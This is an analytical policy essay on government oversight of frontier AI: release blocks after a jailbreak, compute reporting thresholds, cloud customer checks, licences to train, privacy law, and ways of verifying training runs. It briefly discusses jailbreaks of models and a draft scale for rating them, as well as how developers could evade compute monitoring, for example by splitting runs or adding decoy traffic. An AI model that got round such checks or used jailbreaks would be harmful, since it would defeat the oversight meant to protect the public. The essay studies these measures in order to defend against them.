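On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a group that Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* called a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request, described this as a "short-term step", and released the model widely in July. The company was free to refuse the request, but it had just seen a competitor lose two models in an evening. Companies did not legally need the government's permission to release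 a frontier model, but Transformer's conclusion that they now did was fairly accurate about the pressure on them. The voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s had depended on similar pressure, and so did the reported request later in 2026 to pause cryptography research.

An informal review can begin immediately and deal with secret information, and GPT-5.6 reached the public only weeks later than it might have. But a company that gets a bad answer has no decision to appeal, and outsiders cannot tell whether its competitors faced the same questions. Companies may also drop a feature or delay a model because of a private conversation that no record shows. The official approval rates for encryption exports missed such changes too.

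Anthropic objected to the June order but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days earlier its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed such a power, based on outside assessment and with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein also wanted Congress to set standards and a procedure. DeepLearning.AI was warier, since large companies might shape the rules so that few models other than their own could pass. It still preferred a predictable process to improvised orders.

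The best argument for the June letter was speed, since months of public consultation would be absurd if a jailbreak really had released a cyberweapon. Congress could let officials block a model immediately for a few days, then require written reasons and a judge's approval to extend the block. The Commerce Department could also do part of this without a new law. Mayer Brown suggested that it use an existing temporary category of controlled goods to publish the technical features that concern it, so that every developer would know which features were subject to controls.

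Officials would need a way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies have started drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easily others could find them. The companies would be grading their own products, so a government should set the final scale and test the models itself.

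No American law could recall a model that a foreign company has already published, so before officials block a hosted model, they should check whether downloadable models can do the same things. The flaws in Amazon's report would have been a weak reason for blocking, because the open-weight Kimi K2.7 also found them. A jailbreak that unlocked the full browser attacks would have been a much stronger reason, because Kimi K3 still could not carry out those attacks in July.

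## Licensing and monitoring large training runs: who would be watched, and how closely

If a government waits until a model is finished before acting, people may already be able to download another model with the same dangerous capabilities. It could act sooner if it knew who was training large models. Few systems for finding this out have operated, so the evidence about them comes mainly from the texts of rules, simple arithmetic and engineers' designs.

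### Reports above a threshold

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to tell the government about current and planned training, how they protected it against attack, who held the weights, and how the models performed in safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

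Owners of computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power, but only if it could perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second at a single site. That takes about 100,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, or half as many if you count operations on shorter, 8-bit numbers. A company with 20,000 of these chips could have reached 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about five months without having to report its cluster, though it would still have had to report the model.

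In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent version of the reporting rule, with quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when President Trump rescinded the executive order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). There is therefore almost no public record of whether the reports were useful.

The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, report serious incidents and protect the weights. A developer can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can apply the same designation to a model trained with less compute. California's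 SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and counts compute spent on later training, which partly addresses Ball's complaint that older thresholds missed reasoning models. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### How many developers a threshold covers

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about 40% of an H200's rated speed. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the number of chip-days needed for 10<sup>26</sup> operations is

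10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million

The last column below assumes that a chip rents for $2 an hour.

| Threshold | Rule | Chips and time needed | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 2023 US order; California | 10,000 chips for 290 days | $140 million |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | EU AI Act | 10,000 chips for 29 days | $14 million |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | 2023 US order, biological models | 100 chips for 29 days | $140,000 |

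Few companies can spend $140 million on one training run, so a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold covers few of them at first. But a university laboratory with a good grant could reach the biological threshold. According to Sastry and colleagues, one of the main limits of compute governance is that some narrow models need little compute but have dangerous abilities. Officials therefore had a reason to set the biological threshold so low, though it meant academics might have had to describe their security arrangements to the government.

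### How the threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. A tenfold fall takes about 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months at the eight-month rate.

In 2025, Ball gave a faster rate, an efficiency gain of roughly 400% a year. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain, so the compute needed would halve every 5.2 months and fall tenfold in 17 months. He cited no source for the number, though it lies within the earlier range. On these two estimates, a model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in December 2026 would need only 10<sup>25</sup> at some point between May 2028 and March 2029. A developer could then train it on 1,000 chips in 290 days without reaching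 the American threshold. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that most of the measured gains appear only in very large models, so small developers may catch up more slowly than these calculations suggest.

The threshold also covers more companies, because developers are buying more chips. GPT-4 was the first model to pass the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, and by June 2025, about two years later, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it. A fixed threshold therefore covers a growing number of ordinary models while missing some that were trained with less compute but have abilities that once worried officials.

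Officials can keep the threshold and miss those models, or lower it and watch many more people. Lowering a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold a hundredfold would cover anyone able to spend about $1.4 million. A low threshold can lead to a very large number of reports, as it has in banking. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, an amount that stayed the same for more than 50 years while inflation removed most of its value. In the 2023 fiscal year, banks and other businesses filed about 20.8 million of these reports.

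Ball would regulate the leading companies instead of individual models, which would cover everything they train, including small models and frequent updates. California's revenue test partly does this. Both approaches spare small firms, but neither would find a little-known company with an unusually dangerous model. Officials could also regulate models by what they can do, though they would have to know a model existed before they could test it. Compute is a poor measure of danger, but officials can use it fairly well to decide which developers to ask about their models first.

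### Customer checks in the cloud

A company that rents chips from a cloud provider may not appear in any register of data centres, so the 2023 order also called for cloud companies to check their customers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would have required a cloud company to record each foreign customer's name, address, email, telephone number and means of payment, and to log the IP address, date and time whenever the customer used the account. It would have had to keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

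The proposed requirements had no compute threshold and covered even free trials and the cheapest rented servers, so a Kenyan student hosting a small website would have had to give the same details as a foreign AI company. American customers were exempt, but the cloud company first had to establish that they were American. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models raised the same difficulty.

The duty to report training runs was separate and much narrower. If a foreign customer's work could produce a large model capable of aiding cyberattacks, the cloud company would have had 15 days to tell the department. It would have reported the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, and any theft of weights in the previous four years. Only these reports would have gone to the government automatically, while the cloud company would have kept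 the identity records until investigators asked for them.

The proposal also let the department bar a foreign person, or customers from a whole country, from American cloud services. This power had better safeguards than the June order. Officials had to give written, unclassified reasons, cloud companies did not have to act for 180 days, and a ban lapsed after a year unless the department published a renewal notice.

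The department had not finalised the rule by March 2025, and apparently still has not. By then, President Trump had rescinded one of the two orders behind it. The other, which he signed in January 2021, supports identity checks but does not mention training runs.

Export rules create some customer checks anyway. Under BIS's January 2025 *AI Diffusion Rule*, which also covered model weights, cloud companies were to treat helping to train a controlled model for a company based in certain countries as a warning sign. The administration stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025. But according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, officials also told businesses that access to computing power could itself be a warning sign, and that they must either resolve it or get a licence.

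A cloud company that could be penalized will probably respond to a vague warning sign by asking its customers for more information. Unlike the 2024 proposal, warning signs come with no fixed list of what to collect. A published rule with a short list could therefore protect privacy better than the present arrangement, if it applied only to customers renting thousands of chips.

### Permission to train

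A licence would go further than a report because the developer would have to wait for approval. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supported a power to block the deployment of finished models. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but outlined a law that would also let the government stop some training.

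Under the proposal described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with "roughly employee-like access". The government could block a release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Companies would also have to wait, for 60 to 90 days according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), before using a much stronger model to help build the next one; Anthropic already waits 14 days.

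Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter for technology investors, described the result as close to a licence to train. Parekh also noted that in September Amodei had considered limiting the compute that companies use for research, but that Amodei now prefers to block models that reach certain abilities without matching safeguards. This approach rewards companies for making models safer.

Limits on ability require more intrusive monitoring than limits on compute. An inspector can check a compute limit by counting chips and the hours they run. To check that employees are not using a new model to improve its successor, the inspector would need to know what they ask it to do, and perhaps read the code it writes. A company's research records are among its most valuable secrets, so the choice of inspector would matter a great deal.

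Delay could also work as a punishment. If a company rents 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each, leaving them idle costs $480,000 a day. A company that won its appeal after three months would have lost over $40 million, so a deadline for the agency's decision would matter as much as the right to appeal.

David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to hold back smaller rivals. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that compliance is a fixed cost that big laboratories can absorb but makers of small, customised models cannot. Gupta and Reddie, who have no evident stake in the dispute, also argue that large firms can afford reporting and secure facilities while many small laboratories and public-interest researchers cannot. They add that when regulators depend on a few companies for evidence, those companies gain influence over which risks the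 regulators study.

The charge is weaker against rules for the largest training runs. A company spending $140 million on compute can pay for a risk assessment, and Amodei's outline is aimed at frontier models, not the small custom models Sacks mentioned. A power to block training would also affect Anthropic before most of its competitors. But safety advocates also worry about small downloadable models, as VandeHei and Allen noted, and Sacks would be largely right if the rules covered those too.

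In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei replied in November that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. That answers part of Karpf's objection, but Congress would still need experts from outside the companies to write the tests.

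### From chip counts to training data

The designs collect very different information, and the harm from a leak rises quickly as inspectors get closer to a developer's work:

| Information | What it reveals | Who loses most from a leak | Other uses it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | A company's capacity and expansion plans | Data-centre owners | Trade disputes, sabotage |
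| Customer's identity | Who rents computing power, when and from where | People who need anonymity, such as exiled journalists | Ordinary policing, immigration checks, political surveillance |
| Type of work | Whether a customer is training a model, and how large it is | Developers with unannounced products | Share trading, favours to rivals |
| Code and data | Research methods and any personal records in the data | Developers, and people who never dealt with them | Copying, searches of private records |

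American law only weakly protects much of this information when another company holds it. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that bank customers had no constitutional right to keep their bank's records about them from the government. The Court made an exception for phone-location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) because they reveal so much about a person's life. A log of when and where someone connects to a rented server resembles both kinds of record, and the Court has not decided how to treat such logs.

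Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, investigators can get a cloud customer's name, address, payment details and connection times with a subpoena, which needs no judge's approval in advance. The Commerce Department's proposal would have made cloud companies collect nearly the same information about foreign customers. Foreigners living abroad have even less protection, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches did not cover a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico.

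Businesses can object to inspections more easily than their customers can. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to challenge a request first. A cloud company could make the same argument. But the ruling protects the business, so customers must rely on the business to object.

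Investigators generally need a warrant to read code or data that a customer stores on rented machines. A licence to train could get around that protection by requiring the customer to give inspectors access. Congress would have to specify what inspectors may read, copy and pass on.

Governments have also stretched laws on business records before. After 2001 the NSA used one to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had not authorised this. The Commerce Department's proposal limited how customers' records could be shared but allowed any lawful access, so police could have asked for them in cases unrelated to AI or hacking. A better rule would forbid such uses and require the deletion of records on customers whose training runs turned out to be small.

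### Checking a claim without seeing the model

Sastry and colleagues noted that some ideas for governing compute were already being piloted while others needed fundamental research. Privacy-preserving methods for checking training runs vary just as much in readiness.

The simplest and least intrusive way to monitor training runs is to use a cloud company's billing records. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours rented gives the most compute a customer could have used, without anyone inspecting the work. A customer can evade this check by splitting a run among several cloud companies under different names. Catching this would require comparing customers' identities across companies, which creates pressure for more intrusive monitoring.

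A cloud company can also guess what type of work a customer is running without inspecting the work itself. During training, thousands of chips usually exchange data in a steady rhythm, while a chatbot's traffic rises and falls with its users' activity. These patterns can distinguish the two fairly well when customers are honest, but a developer with something to hide could add misleading traffic.

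Yonadav Shavit proposed a stronger check in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a Google DeepMind model:

1. From time to time, each chip records a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, using a one-way function like the one that Bernstein turned into a cipher. Nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint.
2. The developer keeps a detailed record of the training run, including saved copies of the weights.
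3. An inspector picks chips at random and reads their fingerprints.
4. The developer shows that its record accounts for those fingerprints. Computers that both sides trust repeat short stretches of the training and report only whether the results match.

An inspector would not need to examine many chips. Suppose a company secretly uses 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden run. Each randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of being innocent, so the chance of finding at least one guilty chip among 300 is

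1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%

The method cannot find chips that the inspector does not know about, such as smuggled ones. It also needs chips that record fingerprints accurately. Nobody has tried the whole system on a frontier training run.

Some chips already on sale can produce a signed statement of which software they are running. This would let an inspector confirm that a company is running an approved measuring program without seeing the company's data. But in October 2025 researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the secret keys used to sign such statements from computers with Intel and AMD processors. They also showed that an attacker could use the stolen keys to undermine the same kind of protection on Nvidia's AI chips. The attacker must be able to open the computer, so a guarded building protects customers who rent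 machines there, but it does little to protect an inspector from a company that owns the building.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs, and it does not depend on trusting the chip. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues built such proofs for training neural networks, and needed about 15 minutes to prove one step for a model with 10 million weights. Frontier models have many thousands of times as many weights and train for a very large number of steps, so this method is far from practical for them.

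For now, a regulator could reliably count chips and hours in known data centres, but would have to trust the developer or an inspector for almost everything else. Even with perfect proof of how much compute a run used, finding out what the model could do would still take tests.

### A few data centres or everyone's messages

Supporters of compute governance can fairly reply that monitoring training runs is very different from key escrow. Clipper would have let officials decrypt private conversations, and CALEA requires telephone companies to be able to wiretap any customer. A report on a 10,000-chip training run is about a company that has spent perhaps $140 million, and it need not include anything a private person wrote.

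The reply works well for chip counts and reports on very large runs, but badly for the identity checks in the 2024 proposal, which would have applied to anyone renting a server. It also gets weaker each time officials lower a compute threshold to keep up with better algorithms.

Data centres train new models and run finished ones, which handle the questions and documents of hundreds of millions of people. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argued that controls on chips alone would fail and proposed adding compute thresholds, checks on who accesses frontier models through the cloud, and limits on "what queries can be run, at what scale and by whom". Governments would find it harder to evade several kinds of control than one. But a person or a machine has to read queries to enforce limits on their content, so the comparison with reading everyone's messages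 is accurate for those limits.

AI companies already screen customers' queries for misuse, and an evaluator with an employee's access might see those queries too. Congress could limit evaluators to records of training and safety tests, and require a warrant before any official reads what a customer typed. It could also require a public vote or a published justification before anyone lowers the compute threshold, so that monitoring does not spread to small developers just because computing has become cheaper.
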